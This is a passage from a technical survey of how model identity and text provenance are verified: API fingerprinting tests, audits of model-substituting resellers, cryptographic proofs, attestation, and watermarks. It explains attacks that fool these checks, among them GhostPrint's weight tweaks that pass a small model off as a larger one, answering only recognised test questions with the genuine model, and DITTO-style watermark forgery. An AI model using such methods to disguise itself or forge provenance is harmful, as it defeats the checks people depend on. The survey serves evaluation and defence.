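This protection is separate from the scheme's resistance to removal. Nasery and colleagues could suppress the secret answers of Chain & Hash, but their attack did not help an accuser make an innocent model produce them. The scheme can therefore miss a stolen model if its host suppresses the answers, but a match can still be good evidence.

Developers could try to protect themselves against false claims by training their models to resist altered pictures. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, this cut the innocent model's rate of telltale answers from 94.3 to 32.5 per cent. But one scheme's compromise threshold was only 29 per cent, so a false claim under that scheme would still have succeeded. The defence also lowered the model's accuracy by about three percentage points, and such training takes three to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

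Liu and colleagues give more of the work to the judge, who could write the questions instead of accepting the accuser's. For discovered fingerprints, the judge could do this after a dispute arose, but for trained-in pairs the owner would have to involve the judge before releasing each model. The judge could also train several unrelated models and reject any set of questions that produced a match with them too. An accuser who brought repeated claims might learn how to pass this test, so the judge would have to limit the number of claims or charge for them. OpenBMB ran a simple version of the test in 2024, when it showed its bamboo images to other models built on Llama 3 and found no agreement, but OpenBMB was the accuser and had chosen both the images and the models.

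## Checking which model an API serves

For customers checking an API, the main threat is forgery, because a provider who sells a cheap model under a premium model's name wants the test to find a match. A host who runs a stolen model instead wants its fingerprint to disappear. The two main tests customers can run on text alone, without logprobs, are a classifier called LLMmap and a statistical comparison called model equality testing.

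### LLMmap and its eight questions

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes a classifier that identifies the model behind a service from its answers to eight questions. Asking a model for its name is unreliable. For example, SOLAR, an open model, answered that it was GPT-3, probably because its training data included text from OpenAI's models. Such questions are still useful because even a wrong answer can be characteristic of a model. The researchers also considered harmful requests, which each model tends to refuse in its own words, and questions that mix several languages.

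The classifier was trained on simulated applications with varied standing instructions and degrees of randomness, then tested on settings not used in training. Its accuracy across 42 model versions averaged 95.3 per cent with eight answers and about 90 per cent with three. It did worst on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it confused with a fine-tuned version of the same model. When an application intercepted two kinds of revealing answer, accuracy fell by more than 50 per cent, but a different set of questions restored most of it.

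The basic classifier scores each of the 42 models and reports the one with the highest score. It has no option for "none of these", so it names one of the 42 even if the service runs a model that isn't on the list. The reported name is therefore only the closest match among the 42. *AdaptPrint* (2026) points out that any name the verifier accepts is false when the true model is missing from the list.

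A second version of LLMmap reduces a model's answers to 384 numbers and looks for the nearest entry in a database, so users can add models without retraining it. It was right 91 per cent of the time for models used in training and 81 per cent for models added later. Both figures apply only when the model is in the database. A separate program for detecting missing models was right about 82 per cent of the time. Pasquini and colleagues expected missing models to matter only for a short time after a release, but a dishonest provider could fine-tune a private model that nobody ever adds. In a comparison in *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), LLMmap ranked the true parent first for only 5 of 22 derived models.

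Newer classifiers reject an answer that is too far from every known model, but a strict limit also rejects some answers from known models. *CAPTA* (2026), which identifies the models behind AI agents, reports this trade-off for 20 known and five unknown models. With a target of wrongly rejecting 1 per cent of known models, it detected 79.7 per cent of the unknown ones and correctly named 98.6 per cent of the known ones. With a 10 per cent target, it detected 94.5 per cent of the unknown ones and correctly named 89.8 per cent of the known ones. *DistDNA* (2026) improves on LLMmap's detector, but at one of its stricter settings it still accepted about 18 per cent of unknown models as known.

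### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, avoided the list by asking only whether an API's answers follow the same distribution as those of a reference model. The auditor usually gets the reference answers by running the published weights. Both models answer the same prompts several times. The test then measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character, and calculates

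distance = similarity within the reference answers + similarity within the API's answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups

where each similarity is an average over pairs of answers. If the same model wrote everything, answers from different groups are as alike as answers from the same group, and the distance is close to zero. To find out whether a larger distance could be an accident, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the groups many times and see how often the shuffled groups are as far apart.

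With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected quantized and watermarked models at a median rate of 77.4 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. It detected every complete swap of one model for another, except between some Llama models, where the detection rate was about 75 per cent.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, each a single company's service for one Llama model. They flagged 11, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Some of the 11 were as far from Meta's published weights as a different model would be. But a rejection doesn't reveal its cause, which could be quantization, a watermark or a badly implemented setting. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that providers choose their own temperatures, default system prompts and software, usually without documenting them, and that auditing against a single reference makes these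 choices look like substitution. Gao and colleagues allowed for two common levels of numerical precision but not for every legitimate difference.

### Later audits and partial substitution

More recent audits cover closed models, for which the reference answers have to come from the developer's own API. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Eleven endpoints failed LLMmap's identity check, and three more matched the right model but at an unusually large distance.

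The failures are better evidence that something was wrong than of which model was running. Two services' GPT-5 was identified as GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but the match was poor, with distances of 20.9 and 23.5 compared with 13.1 for the official GPT-5. An unlisted model could have been responsible. One service's GPT-5-mini was identified as the full GPT-5, which costs more, so that substitution wouldn't save the service money.

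Passing the check didn't guarantee accurate answers either. LLMmap identified the model at all three services as Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet they answered only about 37 per cent of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.8 per cent for Google's API. The researchers could not establish why.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also built six endpoints whose true models they knew. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3 per cent of cases where the endpoint served the advertised model and missed 5 per cent of substitutions, while model equality testing wrongly flagged 4.7 per cent and missed 18.7 per cent. Chance errors at those rates wouldn't explain 11 failures out of 24. But the trial's three substitutions copied ones that the audit had appeared to find, so error rates may be higher for other substitutions. The researchers conclude that a match is evidence of a model's identity but not proof.

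A provider can also divert only some requests to another model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution and proposes a test that estimates the share of requests diverted. If a provider diverts 10 per cent of requests at random, all eight of LLMmap's questions will reach the genuine model about 43 per cent of the time. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites an earlier finding that model equality testing fails when the provider diverts 20 per cent of requests or fewer.

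### GhostPrint

None of these audits tested a model altered to pass. In June 2026 Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the shadow-API audit, published GhostPrint, an attack that passes off a small model as a larger one. The attacker knows the verifier's method and the general kind of question the verifier asks, can get the large model's answers, and can make inexpensive changes to the small model's weights.

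The team's proofs concern one layer of each network, represented by a matrix W for the large model and W′ for the small one. The imitator may add a correction to W′ of rank at most r, which can change the output in at most r independent directions. If the ranks of W and W′ differ by more than r, no such correction makes the layers agree on every input, so a verifier with unlimited resources could always find a difference.

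Real verifiers ask a narrower range of questions. For those, the best correction leaves an average squared error of at most

‖W − W′‖² × (λᵣ₊₁ + λᵣ₊₂ + … + λ_d)

Here the λ values measure how much the questions vary in each of d directions, in decreasing order. If the questions vary in only r directions, the sum and the error are both zero. Another theorem shows that a correction can also hide every difference from a classifier whose own layer responds to at most r independent features of the output.

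Zhang and colleagues describe the result about questions as a weakness of small query budgets, but the number of questions doesn't appear in the formula. Their variety matters instead, so a thousand rewordings of "Which model is this?" might add little. The proofs make forgery plausible, but they cover only a single layer, so we can't use them to predict how often it will work.

The experiments used three tests: LLMmap, a style classifier trained to tell the small model from the large one, and model equality testing with ten answers. Each cell gives the percentage of audits passed by the unaltered small model, the imitator and the genuine large model, in that order:

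| Small model posing as large | LLMmap | Style classifier | Model equality testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1, 2B as 7B | 12.0 / 95.0 / 92.0 | 7.2 / 58.5 / 98.8 | 6.7 / 23.3 / 100.0 |
| Qwen2, 1.5B as 7B | 4.0 / 76.0 / 81.0 | 7.4 / 71.3 / 98.6 | 33.3 / 40.0 / 96.7 |
| Phi-3, 3.8B as 14B | 6.0 / 80.0 / 91.0 | 28.8 / 64.0 / 77.2 | 43.3 / 60.0 / 96.7 |

The imitators passed LLMmap nearly as often as the genuine models did, and in one case more often. Each imitator's pass rate is the best from six versions, chosen separately for each test, but a single imitator prepared for all three tests still passed LLMmap 77 to 86 per cent of the time.

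The last column is weak evidence of how model equality testing performs at its usual strength, because ten answers are too few. Even the unaltered small Phi-3 passed 43.3 per cent of the time. With 1,000 answers, the test rejected every imitator. Zhang and colleagues consider that many answers impractical for frequent audits, but at the highest price Gao and colleagues paid in 2024, they would have cost less than five dollars.

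LLMmap also rejected nearly all attempts at imitation by models from a different family. A small Gemma model never passed as Qwen2-7B, and a small Qwen2 passed as Gemma-7B only 6 per cent of the time. The style classifier accepted both more than 95 per cent of the time. All of these models are small and date from 2024, and the team did not test the attack on frontier-scale models.

The disguise barely changed the small models' abilities. Their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by less than one percentage point, and their scores on school mathematics problems fell by at most 2.4 points. The Gemma imitator still solved only 8.7 per cent of the mathematics problems, while the model it impersonated solved 49.6 per cent, so a customer who marked the answers would soon notice. With Phi-3 the two scores were closer, at 78.0 and 85.5 per cent.

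A program that can predict a PUF's responses to random challenges reproduces nearly everything the chip can do, whereas a GhostPrint imitator only has to match the behaviour that the test examines. This makes GhostPrint easier to forge, but the rest of the model's behaviour can still be used as evidence of which model the API serves.

### Tests hidden in ordinary conversation

A provider who recognises the test questions can answer only those with the genuine model and use another model for the rest. In the GhostPrint experiments, this tactic passed LLMmap's test 35 to 70 per cent of the time, but it did not help against the style classifier, which used everyday prompts.

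White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, also avoided special questions. To help trace scams back to the companies whose models power them, they built classifiers that identified the model behind a chatbot with 98 per cent accuracy from a few turns of normal conversation. They also tested whether a program could detect that two chatbots shared a hidden system prompt it had never seen. The program ranked a matching pair above a non-matching one about 77 per cent of the time, and 94 per cent when it combined 50 conversations from each chatbot. A scammer has a reason to hide the model but little reason to imitate a particular other one, so the 98 per cent figure may not hold for a provider that uses an attack like GhostPrint.

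### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A cooperating provider can give the customer evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. In a zero-knowledge proof of inference, the provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights. It then sends each answer with a proof that those weights produced it from the customer's prompt. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights, and the provider can't produce a valid proof by running a different model, even one that gives similar answers.

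In 2024, Gao and colleagues dismissed such proofs as far too slow for language models, citing a system that took 41 minutes for one prediction by a small image classifier. Proofs have since become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for an earlier system, zkLLM, on a seven-billion-parameter model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. The proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge and would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 uses, so they suit open models.

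FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the weights and works on a model with 400 billion parameters, but by default each proof checks only one token. Song puts FlashProve's proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to read the same text.

Both systems prove the computation of a version of the model that uses whole numbers instead of the usual floating-point arithmetic, and the provider has to serve that version. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model gives the highest probability to the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. Song's own system leaves normal serving unchanged and checks random samples of the computation. At its default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. On a very small model, proving took about 103 times as long as inference, so Song suggests proving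 about 1 per cent of answers.

Customers have to trust that the cryptography is sound and that the commitment belongs to the advertised model. Anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from an open model's published weights. With a closed model, customers depend on the developer to publish the right commitment. Song cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider commits to hidden weights that are mostly trivial, so a nominally huge model does very little computation.

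### Hardware attestation

Attestation takes much less computation. The provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware measures the software loaded at launch and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This identifies the model only if the measured software also checks the weights.

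On NVIDIA's H100 chips, Song reports a throughput loss of 2.9 per cent with 64 simultaneous requests and 15.4 per cent with one. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports an overhead below 7 per cent for most queries. The attestation itself took about 1.2 seconds in *EnclaveX* (2026).

With attestation, the customer has to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks. Coverage can also be incomplete. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that on one system with several linked Blackwell GPUs, a tenant could not yet verify the software that manages the links. Physical attacks are especially concerning because the provider under suspicion owns the machine. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* quotes an NVIDIA white paper that excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from what the H100's protection covers. Customers can't turn attestation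 on themselves, so it helps only with providers willing to be checked.

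## Watermarks and image fingerprints that can be imitated

A teacher or editor who has only a finished text can look for evidence of its origin only in the words themselves. Developers have begun to add such evidence, partly because European law now requires it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude models that launch in the EU on or after 2 August 2026 will support machine-readable marking from the start.

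### How a watermark shifts word choice

iClarified's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's AI Text, Here's How It Works* (2026) gives the example of a model that could describe the weather equally well as "overcast" or "grey". In the most studied kind of watermark, the green-list watermark, a program combines a secret key with the last few tokens and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount, δ, which multiplies the odds of a green token over a red one by e^δ. Suppose the two words are equally likely, "overcast" is green and "grey" is red. With δ = 2, the odds become 7.4 to 1, so the model writes "overcast" 88 per cent of the time. After other words the lists are different and "grey" may be green, so readers don't notice a constant preference.

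The detector uses the same key to reconstruct the lists and counts the green tokens. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, give the usual score:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. If γ is a quarter, 100 tokens of unmarked text should contain about 25 green ones, give or take four or five. A text with 50 green tokens out of 100 scores 5.8, well above the usual threshold of 4. Unmarked text should exceed that threshold about once in 30,000 times. A 20-token text with the same proportion of green tokens scores only 2.6, so the detector misses it.

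The watermark is also weak where the model has little choice of words, as in a factual passage with only one correct name or number. Android Authority quotes Anthropic's warning that its key can only estimate the likelihood that Claude partly wrote a text. A negative result doesn't show that a person wrote the text, and a positive result may mean only that Claude edited a person's draft.

SynthID, from Google DeepMind, leaves the model's probabilities largely unchanged. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *MarkSec* that it draws several candidate tokens and runs a knockout tournament between them, with a secret key deciding the winners. Its detector also looks for many small preferences that add up over a passage.

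### Why others can learn the pattern

The green lists look random, but the same key and the same preceding tokens always produce the same list. Someone who collects enough watermarked text can learn which words follow others unusually often, without finding the key. This resembles a modeling attack on a strong PUF, which also learns from collected responses. The forgers that Gloaguen and colleagues studied needed a lot of text, about 24 million tokens for one method and 164 million for another.

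A designer can make the watermark harder to forge by letting each list depend on more of the preceding tokens, which gives the forger many more combinations to learn. One of the two methods could not reliably forge a watermark whose lists depended on three tokens. But changing one token then also changes the lists for the next three, so ordinary editing erases the watermark sooner.

Some forgeries don't require the attacker to learn the watermark. Changing a few words in a genuine text can reverse its meaning while leaving most of the green tokens in place. *DualGuard* (2025) proposes a defence with two watermarks, which agree in harmless text and diverge when someone has inserted malicious content.

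### DITTO and the claim of authorship

*DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025; presented at the language-processing conference EACL in March 2026) tests the assumption that a model's watermark in a text proves that the model wrote it. The paper's attacker can collect the target model's outputs but can't see its token probabilities and doesn't know which watermark it uses.

The targets in the main experiments were Llama models with eight and three billion parameters, and smaller Llama models wrote the forgeries. The table shows the percentage of texts that the detector accepted at a threshold meant to let through 1 per cent of unmarked texts. The unmarked texts came from the forging models before the attack:

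| Watermark | Target | Task | Unmarked | Forged | Genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 8B | Book reports | 9 | 70 | 75 |
| Green list | 8B | Creative writing | 14 | 76 or 93 | 82 |
| Green list | 3B | Book reports | 8 | 99 | 79 |
| Green list | 3B | Creative writing | 11 | 86 | 68 |
| SynthID | 8B | Book reports | 9 | 13 | not given |
| SynthID | 8B | Creative writing | 6 | 84 | 98 |
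| SynthID | 3B | Book reports | 7 | 6 | not given |
| SynthID | 3B | Creative writing | 15 | 87 or 89 | 97 |

Where the table has two figures, the paper reports different results for what appears to be the same test. The detector also accepted 6 to 15 per cent of unmarked texts, when it was meant to accept only 1 per cent. But it accepted most of the green-list forgeries, sometimes more often than genuine watermarked text.

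An and colleagues conclude that DITTO has a "universal ability" to imitate such patterns, but their results don't support this. On book reports, the forged SynthID watermark did hardly better than unmarked text. The attack was also weaker when the target came from a different model family, with the detector accepting 43 to 55 per cent of forgeries of GPT-OSS 20B and Phi-4 14B. Still, the attack doesn't have to be universal to disprove the original assumption. A detector that accepts most forgeries of some models can't prove that those models wrote a text when someone has a reason to forge it.

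Forging a watermark is easier than forging one in well-written text. Li and colleagues tested another attack, De-Mark, which also uses the target's token probabilities. The detector accepted 98 to 100 per cent of its forgeries, but only 47 to 64 per cent both passed and met an automatic quality standard. An and colleagues found no consistent loss of quality as they strengthened their attack. However, they measured quality by how predictable the text was to another model, and repetitive text can also score well on that measure.

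### Detecting forged watermarks

Gloaguen and colleagues looked for traces that forgers leave. A forger knows the green tokens only for combinations that appeared often enough in the collected text. For other combinations, the forger has to guess, so forged text tends to have more green tokens in common phrases than in rare ones. The real watermarking program has every list, so it doesn't need to guess.

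Genuine text can still show some connection between phrase frequency and colour, because common phrases often leave the model little choice of words. To correct for this, the provider has its own model continue from the opening of the suspicious text, then compares the continuation with that text. The test requires the secret key and the model, and it applies only to text the detector has already accepted.

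At a setting that wrongly calls about 1 per cent of genuine texts forged, this test recognised the following shares of forgeries, depending on the forging method and the watermark's settings:

| Length in tokens | Forgeries recognised |
|---|---|
| 500 | 16–62% |
| 1,000 | 37–93% |
| 2,000 | 73–100% |
| 3,000 | 91–100% |

Three thousand tokens is more than 2,000 English words. The researchers reached that length by joining texts of 50 to 400 tokens, which a provider could do only if it knew they came from the same source. A single fake news story would often be too short. The results come from forgeries of a Llama 2 model and predate DITTO, so the error rates may not apply to DITTO's forgeries. Gloaguen and colleagues also expect that a forger who chose more carefully what to learn might avoid leaving these traces, and they don't guarantee that the test would catch such a forger.

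The provider also has a conflict of interest. Only it can run the test, and if its model has written something harmful, it would benefit from concluding that the watermark was forged. An outside judge would need access to the key or some other way to check the provider's result.

### Models that inherit a watermark

A model can acquire another model's watermark without anyone intending a forgery. If a developer trains a student model on a teacher's watermarked outputs, the student picks up some of the teacher's word preferences, an effect researchers call radioactivity. An and colleagues found that student models trained on green-list text, with no further attempt at imitation, wrote texts that the teacher's detector accepted 34 to 93 per cent of the time. For SynthID, the range was 11 to 43 per cent.

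A watermark that passes from a teacher model to a student trained on its outputs can be useful evidence of copying. *TextSeal* (2026) describes a test that shows the student the teacher's texts one token at a time and checks whether its predictions lean towards the tokens that the teacher's watermark key favours. The students improved by 10 to 15 per cent on school mathematics problems, and the watermark made no significant difference to what they learned, so a developer who copied the outputs would notice no loss of quality. *Watermark Basins* (2026) also found that students of a watermarked 14-billion-parameter teacher did as well as a student of an unmarked one. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) reports that a mark can pass even to a student that sees only the teacher's scores for its answers and none of the teacher's writing. This mark was still detectable after further training, although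 deliberate removal weakened it.

The absence of an inherited watermark proves little, because An and colleagues cite earlier work in which paraphrasing the training texts largely erased it. Finding one is better evidence, but only that the model was trained on watermarked text. Such text spreads across the web, so a developer could train on it without ever querying the teacher.

An accuser also has to fix the key in advance, because someone who tried 30,000 keys on the same text would expect about one to exceed the threshold by chance. A timestamped commitment, like the one Liu and colleagues require for ownership fingerprints, would prevent this.

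Because a student model can inherit its teacher's watermark, someone who has only the finished text can't tell from a match whether the teacher or a student wrote it. People could then blame a provider for a harmful text from a model it has never seen.

### The distillation accusations of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls their advisory the government's most detailed public account of the practice. A watermark inherited from an American model would have been relevant evidence, and Kimi K3, the Moonshot model at the centre of the dispute, can be tested for one.

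The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) names the companies, the models they allegedly copied, and the proxies and resellers they allegedly used to reach those models. Its account of DeepSeek and Moonshot includes no logs, sample outputs or watermark tests that outsiders could check. At least one date also looks wrong. The advisory says DeepSeek copied Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025.

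Anthropic had published more about its methods. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes three campaigns to particular laboratories from IP addresses, details of the requests, the infrastructure behind them and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Lawfare gives Anthropic's totals as 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If accurate, the records are good evidence of who sent the requests, but not of what happened to the answers. An inherited watermark could help show that a developer had trained on the answers, but the DeepSeek campaign took place before Anthropic's commitment to mark Claude's text came into effect.

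The published evidence therefore consists of statements by the agencies and companies about records only they can see. The accusations may well be true, but nobody has published a fingerprint match to support them.

### Fingerprints of image generators

Image generators leave faint regularities in their pictures even when nobody adds a watermark. Yao and Juarez (2026), in *Smudged Fingerprints*, tested 14 methods that use these regularities to identify which generator made an image. The test images were faces from 12 generators (six GANs, three VAEs and three diffusion models). Without an attack, the methods' accuracy ranged from 24 to 98 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent for guessing.

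The attacker could change each picture only slightly, so that people wouldn't notice. Yao and Juarez considered three levels of access. A white-box attacker had the whole identification system. A black-box attacker knew only which generators were on the list and could collect images from them. The weakest attacker knew nothing about the system and could only edit the image, for example by blurring or resizing it.

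The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against seven of the methods. Forgery means making the system name one particular generator, chosen at random:

| What the method examines | Accuracy without attack | Removal, white-box | Removal, black-box | Forgery, white-box | Forgery, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features learned by a neural network | 98.5 | 100.0 | 78.2 | 99.6 | 5.7 |
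| Frequency statistics of small blocks | 94.9 | 100.0 | 92.7 | 98.9 | 14.0 |
| Neighbouring pixel values | 91.0 | 97.5 | 84.8 | 51.6 | 11.3 |
| Frequency differences from real photos | 84.2 | 31.1 | 70.6 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Decay of fine detail | 79.0 | 99.1 | 99.8 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| Noise left after smoothing | 66.7 | 100.0 | 9.6 | 97.9 | 0.5 |
| Pixel differences from real photos | 63.8 | 91.4 | 2.3 | 16.4 | 0.0 |

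Removal was easier than forgery. White-box removal succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time against 11 of the 14 methods, and black-box removal succeeded more than half the time against nine. Even the weakest attacker could defeat six methods more than half the time by shrinking the image to 90 per cent of its size and enlarging it again.

Forgery depended much more on access. With white-box access, it succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time against four methods, including the most accurate one, but black-box attacks succeeded at most 25.5 per cent of the time. An attack that only disrupted the fingerprint would still get the image attributed to the chosen generator about 9 per cent of the time if the wrong answers were spread evenly over the other 11 generators. Most of the black-box forgery rates are close to that or lower.

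The two methods at the bottom of the table resisted black-box attacks well, but they misidentified about a third of images even without an attack. The 31.1 per cent success rate of white-box removal against frequency differences doesn't show resistance, because an attacker with full access could use the black-box attack instead and succeed 70.6 per cent of the time.

Methods whose fingerprints were easier to remove were generally also easier to forge, but generators whose fingerprints were harder to remove tended to be easier to impersonate. Yao and Juarez also expect forgery to become harder as the list of generators grows. With only two on the list, removing one generator's fingerprint amounts to forging the other's.

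These results don't show that natural fingerprints are generally harder to forge than watermarks. Yao and Juarez's attacker had to start with a finished image and make only invisible changes, while DITTO's attacker could write whatever text suited the forgery. The image attacks were also general-purpose, and Yao and Juarez expect that attacks designed for a particular fingerprinting method could do better.

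### Watermarks built on digital signatures

*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) replaces the learnable pattern with cryptography, as the designers of the lattice PUF did for chips. With a digital signature, the owner signs a message using a secret key, and anyone can check the signature using a public key, but the public key doesn't help them sign anything else.

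A program can hide such a signature in generated text. The model writes the first block of text as usual. The program then signs each block and hides the signature in the word choices of the next. The detector extracts the signature from each block after the first and checks it against the previous block.

Earlier watermarks of this kind failed if anyone changed a single character of a signed block. Lin and colleagues instead sign a special hash of the block. An ordinary hash changes completely after any edit, but comparing two of these hashes shows whether the underlying texts differ in only a few places. The detector can therefore accept a lightly edited block and reject a substantially different one. It can also recover the original wording, so if someone changed "the drug is now approved" to "the drug is not approved", the watermark might survive, but the detector could show what the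 model had written.

Lin and colleagues prove that no efficient attacker can produce a text that passes the check unless it is close to one the watermarked model wrote for that attacker. This holds even if the attacker has the public key and requests any number of watermarked texts. The result is much stronger than resistance to known attacks. It rests on the standard assumptions that nobody can forge the underlying digital signatures or find two inputs with the same ordinary hash. The guarantee does not cover the final block, because no later block contains its signature.

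Proving that the watermark is undetectable without a key and survives editing requires further assumptions. The version with a secret detection key assumes that learning parity with noise is hard, a problem related to the learning-with-errors problem behind the lattice PUF. The version with a public key relies on an idealised model of hash functions. Both versions need text that leaves the model enough freedom to hide a signature, which short or factual answers may not provide.

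The watermark is guaranteed to survive only substitutions, where an editor replaces parts of the text without changing its length. It tolerates changes to a fixed share of each block if the detection key is secret, but that share shrinks as the blocks get longer if the key is public. Inserting or deleting a word shifts everything after it, so the guarantee doesn't cover a paraphrase or a text with an insertion in every block. Lin and colleagues believe that a version for insertions and deletions is feasible. Their paper is theoretical and includes no tests on a working language model.

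The scheme would also end most of the confusion caused by student models inheriting a teacher's watermark. A student could not sign new text, so it could reproduce a valid watermark only by repeating a signed passage almost word for word. But the teacher's developer would lose the statistical trace that could reveal distillation, except where the student had memorised whole passages.

This protection depends on the secret signing key. Anyone who obtained it could put a valid watermark on any text, and no detector could tell that text from the model's own work. Green-list watermarks are more exposed because the detector uses the same key as the generator, so anyone who can run the detector can also forge the watermark. After a leak, the owner could switch to a new key. But text carries no reliable date, so watermarks made with the old key would no longer prove anything, even on genuine older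 texts, unless someone had recorded those texts before the leak.

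## Signatures in a model's token probabilities and rankings

A provider has to build a watermark like that of Lin and colleagues into its text generation, but a model's signature takes no such work because it follows from the arithmetic of the final layer. Two papers make the strongest published claims that a signature is hard to forge. Finlayson and colleagues use a model's token probabilities and call their ellipse signature "forgery-resistant". Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) use only the order of the tokens and make a stronger claim in their title, *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*.

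### From a sphere to an ellipse

Before its final layer, a language model condenses the preceding text into a list of d numbers called the hidden state. The hidden size d is typically in the thousands, much smaller than the vocabulary. Nearly all current models then normalise the hidden state by dividing every number by a common factor, so that the list, treated as a point in d-dimensional space, is always the same distance from the origin and therefore lies on a sphere.

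Most models next stretch each number by a learned factor γ and shift it by a learned amount β. The final layer then multiplies the result by a matrix W, which has one row for each token:

scores = W(γ ⊙ x̂ + β)

Here x̂ is the normalised hidden state, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. These operations turn the sphere into an ellipsoid, which sits inside the much larger space of possible scores as a comet's flat orbit sits in three-dimensional space.

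Consider a toy model with two hidden numbers, x and y, and four tokens. Normalisation ensures that x² + y² = 1, and the final layer gives these scores:

A = 2x, B = y, C = x + y, D = −x − y

The hidden state (0.6, 0.8) gives the scores A = 1.2, B = 0.8, C = 1.4 and D = −1.4. For any hidden state, C = A/2 + B and D = −C. Earlier signatures relied only on linear constraints like these. They are easy to forge because an attacker can learn the constraints from roughly d outputs and then choose scores that satisfy them, such as 2, 1, 2 and −2.

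Genuine scores must also lie on the ellipse (A/2)² + B² = 1, and those forged scores do not. To check them, the verifier reverses the final layer and gets x = 1 and y = 1, an arrow of length 1.41. A genuine output would give a length of 1, so the verifier measures the forgery's distance from the ellipse as 0.41.

An API returns logprobs rather than scores, but at each step the two differ by the same constant for every token. Subtracting the average from each list removes the constant, and the adjusted scores still lie on an ellipse. The verifier needs only W, γ and β.

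Finlayson and colleagues tested the signature on four open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters and on an earlier checkpoint (a saved training state) of one of them. They first adjusted each model's outputs to satisfy the other models' linear constraints, so that the models could be distinguished only by the ellipse. The model that produced an output was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude.

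Some API settings affect the check. A constant temperature, which rescales all the scores, moves every output the same distance off the ellipse, and a verifier can still recognise this shift. If the API shows fewer than d tokens, the verifier sees only a projection of the ellipse onto fewer dimensions. An output outside that projection must come from another model, but an output inside it is only weak evidence of which model produced it.

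### The cost of recovering an ellipse

The only known way to forge an ellipse signature is to work out the ellipse from genuine outputs. The general equation for such a surface has a coefficient for every product of two coordinates, including squares, and one for every single coordinate. That makes d(d + 1)/2 + d, or d(d + 3)/2, unknown coefficients. Each output supplies one equation, so the attacker needs about as many outputs as there are coefficients:

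- For d = 2, an ordinary flat ellipse, 2 × 5/2 = 5 points.
- For d = 512, 512 × 515/2 = 131,840 outputs.
- For d = 4,096, the hidden size of Llama 3 8B, 4,096 × 4,099/2 = 8,394,752 outputs.

If the attacker has too few outputs, many ellipses pass through all of them, and any proposed new point misses at least one of those ellipses. A faster computer doesn't help, because the information is missing. Enough outputs determine the ellipse, and its secrecy then depends only on how much computation it takes to find.

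Collecting the outputs takes on the order of d³ log d queries, where d is the model's hidden size. The number of outputs needed grows with d², and an API that reveals only a few logprobs at a time requires about d queries per output. The log d factor accounts for longer prompts, which are needed because there aren't enough one-token prompts to produce millions of different outputs. Doubling the hidden size therefore makes the full set of queries slightly more than eight times as expensive.

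Fitting the ellipse means solving about d²/2 equations with as many unknowns. Standard methods take time proportional to the cube of that number, or d⁶, so doubling the hidden size multiplies the time by 64. Finlayson and colleagues estimated both costs, using OpenAI's prices of 16 September 2025:

| Target | Hidden size | Outputs needed | Price of queries | Fitting time on 64 CPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
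| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 | 4 years |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | at most 4,650 | 10.8 million | $150,699 | not given |
| A 70-billion-parameter model | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million | 16,167 years |

The last price is hypothetical and assumes the model costs as much to query as gpt-4-turbo. A large company or a government could afford it, so the fitting time is the greater obstacle. But the researchers timed only ellipses with 8 to 256 dimensions, and they advise taking the extrapolated times "with a grain of salt". Going from 256 dimensions to 8,192 multiplies d⁶ by about a billion.

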